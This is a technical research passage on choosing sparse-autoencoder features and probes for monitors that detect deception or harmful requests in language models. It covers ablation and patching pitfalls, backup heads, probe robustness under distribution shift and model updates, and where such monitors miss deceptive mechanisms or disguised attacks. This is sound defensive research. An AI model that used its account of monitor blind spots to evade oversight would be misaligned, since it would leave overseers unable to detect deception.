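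Suppose a model answers deceptively (Y = 1) if feature A or feature B is on, and honestly (Y = 0) otherwise. Both features are on in the deceptive run and off in the honest run. The table compares this model with one that answers deceptively only if both A and B are on. The gradients come from the formulas Y = 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B) for the first model and Y = AB for the second.

| Test | Change in Y if A or B is enough | Change in Y if both are needed |
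|---|---|---|
| Remove A from the deceptive run | 0 | 1 |
| Remove B from the deceptive run | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both from the deceptive run | 1 | 1 |
| Add A alone to the honest run | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient for A in the deceptive run | 0 | 1 |

In the OR model, ablating one feature at a time and using gradients both give the two drivers a score of zero. Removing both drivers together, or adding either one to the honest run, reveals them. In the AND model, ablating a single feature reveals the drivers, but adding a single feature does not.

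Varied texts help only if A and B sometimes fire separately. If they are independent and each is on half the time, ablating A changes the answer on the quarter of texts where A is on and B is off. If they always fire together, ablating A never changes the answer. With the model's answer as the label, the usual SAE ranking gives A a larger difference in averages when the features always fire together (1) than when they are independent (0.67). Dependence on the label is therefore strongest where single ablation fails, which is a good reason to use both methods.

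Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, express the gap between the two directions of patching as an interaction:

effect of removing = effect of adding + interaction.

For feature A the interaction is −1 in the OR model and +1 in the AND model. They then ranked the attention heads (units that move information between tokens) of several models by patching in each direction. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 for pairs of prompts that differed in one singular or plural word. It was only 0.509 for the indirect-object task when the second prompt used different names, and 0.15 for the same task in GPT-2 medium. Two experimenters could therefore get quite different lists of important components just by patching in different directions.

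Ablating components as a group can also miss their effects. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a case where removing either of two components changes the output, but removing both does not. This happens if the output depends on A − B and both equal 1. Removing A changes the difference from 0 to −1, removing B changes it to 1, and removing both leaves it at 0. Opposing components also explain how a larger ablation can do less damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while patching only the 26 heads known to perform the task lowered it by about 4.7.

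### Backup components

The best-studied redundancy in a language model also comes from the indirect-object task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three heads in GPT-2 small that normally write the correct name. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, and eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

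Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model. Both can have the same activations, the same gradients and no effect when ablated. Their remedy is to ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a main set S:

score = (size of the effect with S removed) − (size of the effect with S present).

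This takes two runs per candidate on each prompt, plus two that all candidates share, so compute grows linearly with the number of candidates. The score identified the eight backup heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for single ablation. A gradient-based version did almost as well, which would matter for an SAE with many latents. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the result depended on which heads they removed.

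The method needs a main set to start from, and the indirect-object task may be close to a best case for it. In twelve tests covering four mechanisms, the rank correlation between the score and how much repair each head contributed averaged only 0.12. The experiments used attention heads, and SAE latents may behave differently.

Backups usually hide only part of a component's effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss. In 2024, Mueller knew of no large language model shown to contain the pure OR case, where two components are active at once and either alone is enough, and he noted that effects more often add up. Tests therefore probably rarely measure an effect of exactly zero for a component that matters. They are more likely to rank an important feature with strong backups below a weaker feature with none. *Every Ablation Is a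 Dose* (2026) adds that some apparent repair comes from components that already oppose the main ones in the intact model.

Redundancy can also mask an SAE latent's effect in an ablation test. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour it was known to accompany. This is partly because several latents can share a representation, and partly because the model can recover the same information from other tokens. Such redundancy may also help explain why GPT-2 still named the right person 98 per cent of the time after Munigety removed fifteen name latents.

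### One latent, many effects

Ranking latents by average effect assumes that each latent does roughly the same thing every time it fires. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tested this in Gemma-2-2B in July 2026, using three types of SAE at one layer. The procedure ablates one latent in up to 64 contexts where it fires and records how the logit of every vocabulary token changes. It compares the SAE's reconstruction with and without the latent, so the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't count as part of the effect.

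Each ablation shifts the logits in some direction. If a latent has one stable effect, these directions are nearly the same, and the average cosine between them is close to 1. The analysis also tests for more complicated patterns, such as effects that vary within a few dimensions.

The table compares two kinds of latent. Some fire on at least 90 per cent of the examples of an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule. Others help to encode a fact, namely which country a city is in. It adds up the results for the three SAEs and leaves out latents with too few measurable effects.

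| Latents | Total | One stable direction | Other simple pattern | Scattered | No defined pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 239 | 3 | 3 | 74 | 159 |
| Facts | 10,632 | 25 | 2,058 | 2,589 | 5,960 |

Very few latents, whether for operations or facts, had effects in one stable direction. Among the latents that were assigned a pattern, 93 per cent of those for operations had scattered effects, compared with 55 per cent of those for facts. This comparison covers only a minority of latents, because most were assigned no pattern. The results also come from one layer of a small model and mostly artificial prompts.

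A latent that helps the model copy should have scattered effects, raising "apple" in one prompt and "car" in the next. Suppose it always raises the logit of the word to be copied by 1, and that word is "apple" in 1 of 100 prompts. Its average effect is then 1 on the correct word but 0.01 on "apple", so a ranking based on "apple" alone would miss it. A builder looking for deception could make the same mistake by measuring the effect on one particular lie.

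### Massive activations at the top of the ranking

A large ablation effect can also come from the way an SAE happens to divide up an activation. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked latents by how much ablating each one worsened the model's next-token prediction. They then retrained the SAE from a different random start and checked whether the top 50 latents had close matches in the new SAE. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 did not. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no close match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents.

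The cause is massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates at certain tokens. In the middle layers of the models studied, 70 to 99.9 per cent of all the variance lay along a single direction as a result. An SAE can rebuild a value along that direction from many different combinations of latents. For example,

(10, 0) = 5 × (1, 1) + 5 × (1, −1).

The second coordinates cancel, so ablating the first latent leaves (5, −5), where the second coordinate is −5 instead of the original 0. The resulting damage is weak evidence of whether the latent carries a useful concept. Delisle and Tan confirmed this in four models by removing only the part of each top latent outside the dominant direction, which reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the damage.

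Whether the problem occurs depends on the model and the SAE. It affected seven of the ten models, but 87 and 92 per cent of the top latents in the two Gemma-2 models had matches. The problem also did not occur in SAEs trained with a direct penalty on the size of their latents' values.

A simple fix for an existing SAE is to leave out every latent whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is at least 0.01. When Delisle and Tan did this, they removed fewer than 4 per cent of the latents, and between 77.5 and 96 per cent of the new top 50 had matches. In GPT-2 the new top 50 had a much smaller average effect than the old, 0.013 instead of 0.097, so the filter swaps latents with large but unstable effects for latents with modest, repeatable ones.

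The filtered lists also worked better for patching. A successful patch switches a model between "is" and "are" when the subject changes, but leaves its choice alone when another noun changes. Patching latents from the original top 50 never succeeded. With the filtered lists, the success rate was 9 per cent in GPT-2, 32 per cent in Pythia-1.4B and 4 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. These rates are still low, so a repeatable latent does not necessarily give good control over a particular behaviour.

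### Changes in which features are active

Changing one latent can also change which latents are active in the next layer. Many SAEs use a TopK rule, which keeps the k latents with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied five pairs of such SAEs on small Pythia models. Zeroing one latent changed the set of active latents in the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases.

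Many inactive latents have scores just below the cutoff, so a small change can bring one into the active set, raising its value from zero to nearly the cutoff, and push another out. Latents that entered or left the active set accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change in the next layer's values. The usual gradient method misses these switches because it keeps the original set fixed. On one pair, its median error was 0.739 of the size of the true change. Predicting all the scores first and then reapplying the TopK rule reduced the error to 0.121.

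The method that predicted the latents better was worse at predicting the model's behaviour. When Li put the predicted values back into the model on a subject-verb agreement task, the average error in the logit difference was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the usual method and 0.237 for assuming no change. Much of the switching seems to come from the SAE's cutoff, since changes in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct largely cancel it. A builder who sees a "deception" latent switch on after an intervention therefore can't conclude that the model's computation has changed much.

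Running the model again avoids these prediction errors, and in Li's timings it was often also faster. On a data-centre GPU, recomputing 48 interventions at one token took 2.9 milliseconds, while the improved gradient method took 10.3. These times cover one block of a very small model, where rerunning takes little compute.

### A toy model with known features

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check these tests against. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, therefore built a small network that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions. The network learned to represent 22 of them. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations, matched each true feature to the latent with the most similar direction, and tested the matches by ablation and steering.

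In a well-trained SAE, each of the 22 features had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring sign. But two of these latents never fired when their feature was present, despite cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. The network had stored some features in opposite directions, including features 1 and 8, and the SAE had learned a single latent for both. Because SAE latents can't be negative, this latent fired for feature 1 and stayed at zero for feature 8.

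Ablating that latent had no effect on feature 8. Steering it with the sign reversed raised feature 8's output 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average. Steering therefore found a feature that the model represents but ablation missed. A monitor that read the latent's value would also miss feature 8, but one that computed the inner product with the latent's direction could detect it as a negative number.

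In the paper's detailed results for a poorly trained SAE, 17 of all 22 features (77 per cent) had latents that never fired, but only one of those 17 had passed the 0.90 threshold. The abstract wrongly reports that up to 77 per cent of the features that passed had such latents. When Bal repeated the experiment with stricter controls on randomness, 18 features passed and 3 of them (17 per cent) had latents that never fired. A first test on GPT-2 found one such case among seven matches, which is too few to estimate a rate.

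### A workable order for choosing features

A practical procedure can start by shortlisting many latents by their dependence on the label, perhaps 5,000 of the 512,000. A nonlinear measure such as HSIC with a Gaussian kernel detects more kinds of dependence than a difference in averages, and data from several sources make it harder for latents that track a surface cue to fill the list. The shortlist can still miss XOR pairs and suppressors, which have no marginal dependence on the label. Adding the latents with the largest gradient estimates would recover some of these, though not those whose gradients are near zero, and requires one backward pass per text. In models with massive activations, the shortlist should exclude latents aligned with the dominant direction.

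Conditional dependence can then show which latents add information to the others, but it should not be used to discard near-copies. In the kettle example, a method that keeps only one of two perfect duplicates may keep the lamp and drop the current. It is safer to group near-copies and pass on the whole group. This also helps with the next step, because latents that fire together are the most likely to hide each other's effects when ablated one at a time. With few labelled texts the estimates will be poor, and a latent whose partner did not make the shortlist may still look useless.

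The builder next ablates single latents, then whole groups, and then tests each group again after removing the groups with the largest effects. For 200 groups and 500 texts, the two rounds of group ablation take about 200,000 runs, while testing every pair of groups would take about 10 million. Patching latents from deceptive runs into honest ones catches cases that ablation misses because any one of several latents is enough to produce the behaviour. These tests can still miss combinations of three or more groups, or a backup latent that never reached the shortlist.

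*AtP* suggests looking for such misses by intervening on random subsets of the components that the screening rejected. A random half of the rejected latents contains both members of a given OR pair a quarter of the time, so the chance that none of 20 such halves contains both is only 0.3 per cent. But removing half the latents may wreck the model. If each subset is a random tenth instead, the chance that at least one of 20 contains both members is only 18 per cent.

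Each group of features tested needs random control groups of the same size, made up of features that fire about as often and as strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* used 20 control groups for each set. In one test, ablating nine selected latents reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while ablating the controls left it at 93.6 per cent on average. The controls show how much of the fall comes from removing any nine similarly active latents. A feature that has a real but small effect on behaviour can still be missed if that effect is within the variation among the controls.

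Finally, the builder should check that the model still writes coherently and that its predictions on unrelated text have barely changed, because an ablation that makes the model repeat itself will also stop it from deceiving, even if the ablated features have no specific role in deception. This check can wrongly reject a feature that drives the behaviour but is also needed for ordinary language. Passing it doesn't guarantee that the effect will hold on other prompts. The effect of Munigety's name latents fell by more than half when the sentence structure changed, so the builder should also repeat the interventions on reworded prompts.

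## Whether a monitor needs the features that drive behaviour

A monitor only reads features to predict something and never changes them, so a feature that correlates with what it predicts may work as well as a causal driver, as long as the correlation lasts. Finding causal drivers can take hundreds of thousands of model runs, and the tests can still miss a driver if another feature can take its place.

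### The case for a reliable correlate

An unused latent will predict a model's refusals for as long as recognising a harmful request both leads the model to refuse and makes the latent fire. *Feature salience* (2026) makes the same point about medical biomarkers, which can predict a disease in new groups of patients without influencing it, if one stable biological process causes both. Language models may suit this kind of prediction because their weights stay the same from one conversation to the next.

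A feature that drives behaviour can also be a poor predictor of it. The current makes the kettle boil, yet boiling did not follow half the glances at which the current was on. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that some representations in a language model's early layers strongly affected its answer but predicted poorly whether the answer would be right, probably because the model computes them easily whether the answer is right or wrong.

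The strongest evidence that a feature can predict a behaviour without causing it comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers on synthetic tasks where several rules fit the training data perfectly but give different answers on new kinds of input. Attention patterns on familiar data predicted which rule each network would follow on unfamiliar data. Ablation showed that some of these patterns suppressed the rule they predicted. Someone building a monitor only from features that support the behaviour would have discarded those patterns.

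Causal tests matter even less when a monitor predicts a property of the user's message, such as whether it asks for help with a cyberattack, because that label does not depend on what the model does.

### Probes that work on unfamiliar data

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes interactions from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, using conversations that GPT-4o had written. They then tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental-health discussions and conversations in which the model uses tools. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, although nobody had checked whether the probes read features that drive the model's behaviour.

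The score slightly overstates the probe's performance, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, and McKenzie and colleagues discarded the cases it found ambiguous. With false alarms limited to 1 per cent, the best probe caught 43 per cent of high-stakes cases, compared with 55 per cent for the best language-model monitor. A detection rate of 43 per cent is too low for a monitor that acts on its own. A probe used as a first filter can raise far more false alarms, since each one only leads to a second check. One fine-tuned language model did as well when given only the 40 per cent of cases where the probe was least certain as when given all of them.

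Some errors show that the probe relied partly on vocabulary. It flagged a question about walking through "emergency exit doors" with a food delivery, but stopped flagging it once the word "emergency" was removed. It could also miss a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering". So a probe can depend on surface cues and still be useful on average. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run improved it noticeably, and this remedy takes much less effort than a causal analysis.

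The Gemini probes had to cope with a larger shift. Kramár and colleagues trained most of them on about 3,200 examples, none of them long, and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. If 100 harmful tokens each add 10 to a probe's score, an average over 900,000 tokens rises by only about 0.001. The probe they selected instead gives every token j a score vⱼ and a weight αⱼ, takes a weighted average over each window of 10 consecutive tokens, and keeps the highest one:

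score = maxₜ (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), where j runs over the 10 tokens ending at t.

A short harmful passage now counts in full, however long the rest of the prompt is. The table compares this probe with others and with a language model that reads the text. In the disguised attacks, Gemini rewrote a harmful request as part of a story.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
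|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Taking a maximum can cause false alarms on long prompts. A prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 90,000 separate windows, and if each had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, about 9 per cent of harmless prompts would trigger one. One of the other designs caught every long attack but flagged 82 per cent of harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times the training resources.

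A better way of combining scores therefore recovered most of the performance lost under a severe shift, without any causal analysis. It hardly helped with disguised attacks, where the content stays harmful but the wording changes. One would expect features that merely correlate with the label to fail on these attacks, but Gemini 2.5 Flash also missed a fifth of them, so the choice of features may not be the whole explanation.

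### Probes from a handful of examples

A builder may have only a few positive examples of a rare behaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared training probes on equal numbers of positives and negatives with training them on all the available negatives. With 1 to 10 spam emails, adding 1,750 ordinary emails raised the AUROC of the five best kinds of probe by an average of 0.045. With 1 to 10 dishonest answers, adding 340 honest ones raised it by 0.055. The advantage almost disappeared with 50 or more positives.

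They also had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam from the real examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because they learned the style of the generated text. Transfer to text-message spam was mixed. With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate by 3 percentage points.

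The results are encouraging for prediction, although spam is an easy concept for a modern model. They give little evidence about which feature a probe has found. If an SAE had 512,000 latents, each firing independently on a random 1 per cent of texts, then on average about 5,120 would fire on a single positive example, 51 on both of two examples, and 0.5 on all three of three. Many negative examples help rule out latents that fire on nearly every text, but a latent that rarely fires and happened to fire on the one positive would still look like a good detector. Real latents are not independent, so three deceptive answers about finance could share many irrelevant latents.

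If the label is the model's own behaviour, a causal test will make the list of candidate latents much shorter. The builder can ablate the candidates on a single text and keep those that change the answer, though these may matter only for that text.

### A correlate whose link to the driver weakens

The reason to monitor the features that drive a behaviour is that other correlations can fail when circumstances change. Ranking features by their dependence on a label doesn't show which correlations will last. A driving feature affects the behaviour through the model's own computation, so the relation between them should last as long as the model keeps producing the behaviour in the same way.

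Suppose a driver is on in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations. The model deceives in 900 of those and in 100 of the 9,000 where the driver is off. A second latent responds to role-play, because most deception in the monitor builder's data occurred in role-play. It agrees with the driver in 95 per cent of the conversations where the driver is on and 95 per cent of those where it is off. Later, users begin to role-play for harmless reasons and the model begins to deceive outside role-play, so the agreement falls to 60 per cent. Once the driver's state is known, the role-play latent gives no further information about deception.

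| Feature the monitor reads | Agreement with driver | Deceptions missed, of 1,000 | False alarms, of 9,000 honest conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | — | 100 | 100 |
| Role-play latent | 95% | 140 | 540 |
| Role-play latent | 60% | 420 | 3,620 |

On the original data, the role-play latent catches 86 per cent of deceptions and the driver 90 per cent, so the builder might consider either acceptable. After the shift, the monitor that reads the role-play latent misses three times as many deceptions as before, while the one that reads the driver still misses 100. The loss is greater if nobody has time to review all 3,620 false alarms. An operator who can handle only the original 540 false alarms would have to ignore about 85 per cent of the flags, chosen at random, and would miss about 910 of the 1,000 deceptions.

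The driver keeps its advantage only because the example assumes that the driver's relation to deception doesn't change. Suppose the model had a second mechanism for deception, and 600 of the 1,000 cases now used it with the driver inactive. A monitor that read only the driver would miss all 600. A latent that activates after either mechanism produces a false answer could catch most of them, even if the model never uses that latent.

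*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of how detectors adapt to new kinds of data, reports that methods relying on correlation fail when the data shifts and the correlations they learned no longer hold, but that methods assuming the wrong causal structure can do even worse.

An operator who knows both features can check without labels whether they still agree. If agreement fell from 95 to 60 per cent, disagreements would rise from about 5 to about 40 in every 100 conversations, which would be obvious within a day on any busy system. The operator would then know to collect new labels, though they would not know which feature had become unreliable.

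### Predicting correct answers from causal features

The best experimental evidence for monitoring the features that drive behaviour comes from Huang and colleagues, who used five tasks to test whether causal features better predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The tasks required Llama-3-8B-Instruct to identify which of two people receives an object, judge whether a price lies within a range, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and obey an instruction not to reveal anything about Harry Potter. A predictor then used the model's internals or its output probabilities to predict whether the model had answered correctly.

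For each task, the researchers began with a causal account that earlier research had proposed and checked. In the account of the city task, the model reads the city, represents its country, and writes the country's name. The researchers then searched for the part of the activation that carries the middle step. They did this by learning a few directions such that swapping the values along them between two runs had the predicted effect on the answer.

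Their first method, counterfactual simulation, repeats such swaps on each new input. Suppose the model says that Toronto is in Canada. The method takes the part of the activation that should carry the country and puts it into a run about another city that the model is known to answer correctly:

h_new = (I − QᵀQ)h_known + QᵀQh_test,

where the rows of Q are the learned directions, h_test comes from the Toronto run and h_known from the other. If the model really used this step, the second run should now end in "Canada" too. The score is the share of such runs, over several known examples, that give the same answer as the test run.

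Value probing, the second method, takes less compute. It trains a linear classifier to predict the country from the same part of the activation and uses the classifier's highest probability for any country as the score. A low score means the activation lies between countries or far from all of them, which suggests the model may be about to make a mistake.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence in its first few output tokens and with ordinary probes trained on right and wrong answers. They tested two shifts per task, such as new wording, typing errors or another language. The table averages AUROC over the five original tasks and the ten shifted versions.

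| Method | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.904 | 0.862 |
| Probe on the causal variable | 0.902 | 0.781 |
| Value probing | 0.773 | 0.745 |
| Model's confidence | 0.803 | 0.723 |
| Probe at the last prompt token | 0.883 | 0.714 |

They report an average improvement of 13.84 per cent over earlier methods, which is the gap in percentage points between counterfactual simulation and the model's confidence. On the original data, the ordinary last-token probe was only 0.02 behind the causal method, so someone building a monitor who tested only on that data would have had almost no reason to prefer the causal method.

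The next table shows one shift for each task. For confidence, it gives the best of the four versions that Huang and colleagues tried.

| Task | Change | Simulation | Probe on causal variable | Last-token probe | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the object | Chinese names | 0.997 | 0.806 | 0.607 | 0.767 |
| Price within a range | Other currency symbol | 0.856 | 0.693 | 0.627 | 0.631 |
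| Country of a city | Examples from one country | 0.931 | 0.917 | 0.858 | 0.739 |
| Exam questions | Misleading extra option | 0.810 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.770 |
| Harry Potter instruction | Reworded request | 0.772 | 0.650 | 0.648 | 0.739 |

Simulation's advantage over confidence was largest in the first two tasks, where researchers know the mechanism best. For the exam questions, they know only how the model handles a multiple-choice format, and simulation did slightly worse than confidence on the original data. In the city task, the advantage was also larger when the shift was larger. With example cities from Vietnam, the model's accuracy stayed near 90 per cent, and confidence scored 0.903 against 0.932 for simulation. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 per cent and confidence fell to 0.693, while simulation stayed at 0.931.

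### How much of the gain comes from the choice of features

Unlike an ordinary probe, counterfactual simulation reads causal features and intervenes on every new input. A monitor that only selects causal features gets just the first benefit, so the fairest comparison is between two probes of the same kind, one at the last token and one on the causal variable. The average is 0.714 for the last-token probe and 0.781 for the causal-variable probe, a difference of a little under half of the full gain. Value probing also reads causal features, but it was only 0.02 better than confidence.

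This comparison understates how much the right location can help, because it includes the exam and Harry Potter tasks. In those tasks the causal variable sits at the last prompt token, so both probes read the same place and score almost exactly the same. Over the other six shifts, the last-token probe averages 0.697 and the probe at the causal location averages 0.809. This is good evidence that a causal location makes a probe more robust, at least on these three tasks.

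However, the design favoured causal features. Huang and colleagues chose shifts that change the background but not the structure of the task, so the causal account still describes the right way to solve it. If a shift made the model reach correct answers in a different way, a method that looks for the old mechanism could wrongly predict errors.

The bigger gap is between a wrong answer and misconduct. The methods are meant to detect the breakdown of a known process, which is often the cause of a wrong answer. But a deceptive answer may come from a process that is working properly, and nobody has mapped that process as researchers have mapped the choice between two names. Of the five tasks, obeying the instruction about Harry Potter is the closest to a safety problem, and there simulation beat confidence by only 0.03 on reworded requests. On longer passages, confidence scored 0.931, compared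 with 0.846 for value probing and 0.828 for the probe on the causal variable.

Simulation could suit rare misconduct because it needs no examples of wrong answers. It learns from pairs of correctly answered inputs, about 10,000 in these experiments. But it has to rerun the model for every comparison, so checking an answer against 10 known examples would take about 10 times as much compute as producing the answer. Simulation therefore loses the main advantage of activation monitors, their low compute use, and is more suitable for borderline cases than for all traffic.

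### Monitors after a model update

The model can also change while its monitor stays the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, froze the probes, and tested them after twelve kinds of model update. Some updates only compressed the model by storing its weights less precisely (quantisation), while others fine-tuned it with LoRA. Duan ran 2,520 tests, one for each combination of model, probe, layer, update and training sample.

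Compression did little harm. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9 per cent of compression tests and never dropped below 0.70. It fell by that much in 43 per cent of tests after LoRA and in 54 per cent after LoRA on a compressed model. About one in seven tests after any fine-tuning ended with an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Small falls in AUROC could also come with larger losses in detection. For the high-stakes probe, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.014, but the share of cases it caught at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate fell by about 12 percentage points.

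The updated model usually still represented the difference between the classes, but along a direction that the old probe no longer read correctly. In 42 cases that Duan checked, a new probe trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost performance.

Duan repaired the old probes without labels. The method runs the same texts through both versions of the model, fits a map A from the new activations h to the old ones, and applies the frozen probe to Ah. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, by the fairly lenient criterion of recovering half the loss or returning above 0.70. But the probe for personal data, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15, returned to about its original 0.855. Maps fitted to mismatched texts made performance worse, so the repair depends on a real correspondence between the two versions.

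Other work also finds that much of the signal survives training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports successful transfer to distilled reasoning models, even though the relevant direction moves. Alpman (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, found that simple mean-shift probes with no settings to tune transferred best to entirely different models.

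### Whether causal selection would have prevented the drift

Drivers may drift less than unused features. Later layers have to read a driver to use it, so training cannot change its direction much without also changing those layers or the model's behaviour. An unused feature's direction is not constrained in this way. But fine-tuning can change both a driver's direction and the layers that read it, and a frozen probe would then fail even though the feature still drives behaviour.

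Duan did not test which probes read features that drive behaviour. Probes for refusal were the most stable, with large falls in only 7.9 per cent of tests. Other researchers have steered refusal through specific directions in activation space, so this result might seem to favour causal features, but there is a simpler explanation for it.

| Probe | Median AUROC before update | Tests with a large fall |
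|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.993 | 7.9% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | 21.0% |
| Harmful request | 0.946 | 35.9% |
| Personal data | 0.848 | 57.1% |

The probes that separated the classes best before the update also held up best after it. With only four probes, this could be a coincidence, but it makes the refusal probe's stability weak evidence that a probe benefits from reading features that drive behaviour. Some of the updates also trained the models specifically to rewrite text containing personal data, which may have moved the directions that this probe read.

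*Represented but misread* (2026) gives a reason for caution about monitoring the features that drive behaviour. Its probes for a text's authorship transferred between a base model and its finished version with little loss when they read the text's tokens, but less well when they read the position where the model forms its answer. If the features that drive an answer tend to be near that position, a monitor that reads them could need repair more often than one that reads the input.

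Realignment is the more direct remedy for this kind of failure. Causal selection before an update could identify which feature to read, but not where its direction lies afterwards. Interventions on the updated model would also be useful for checking whether the model still uses the feature, because a realigned probe can read a feature perfectly even after the model has stopped using it.

### What each use requires of a feature

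Flagging a behaviour requires only predicting it, so a correlated feature is good enough if it works on data from sources that the builder did not train on, catches enough cases at a tolerable rate of false alarms, and is retested whenever the model or its users change. For example, Munigety's name latents still detected their names perfectly after a rewording that halved their causal effect. For flagging, time is probably better spent on varied labelled data than on causal analysis. The exception is a rare behaviour with too few known cases for the labels to distinguish between the many candidate features, which an intervention can do.

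Explaining an individual decision requires a feature that drives the behaviour. Telling a user that a model refused because it recognised a threat implies that it would have answered if it had not recognised one, and a correlation cannot establish that. Reading internal features has not yet made such claims easier to judge. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* tested how well predictors could tell whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Predictors given an SAE or another tool for reading activations were no more accurate than one given only the transcript.

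Suppressing a behaviour requires a feature that drives it and whose effect persists despite backups and rewording, so Munigety's latents are a poor choice for this purpose. A system that both flags a behaviour and intervenes on it may therefore work better with a different set of features for each task.

An auditor wants to know what a model might do in untested situations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes using a model's internals to anticipate its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and to design tests for likely failures, but describes detecting such failures as still a significant challenge. Causal features help if the same mechanism operates in the new situation, as it did in the tasks Huang and colleagues used. They are not always necessary, since Li and colleagues made successful forecasts from patterns that worked against the predicted rule.

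Showing that a model has no mechanism for deception is much harder than monitoring it for deception, because an auditor would have to rule out every mechanism that could produce the behaviour, including dormant backups. A year without alarms from a monitor is weak evidence that no such mechanism exists, since the monitor may track only one of the possible mechanisms.
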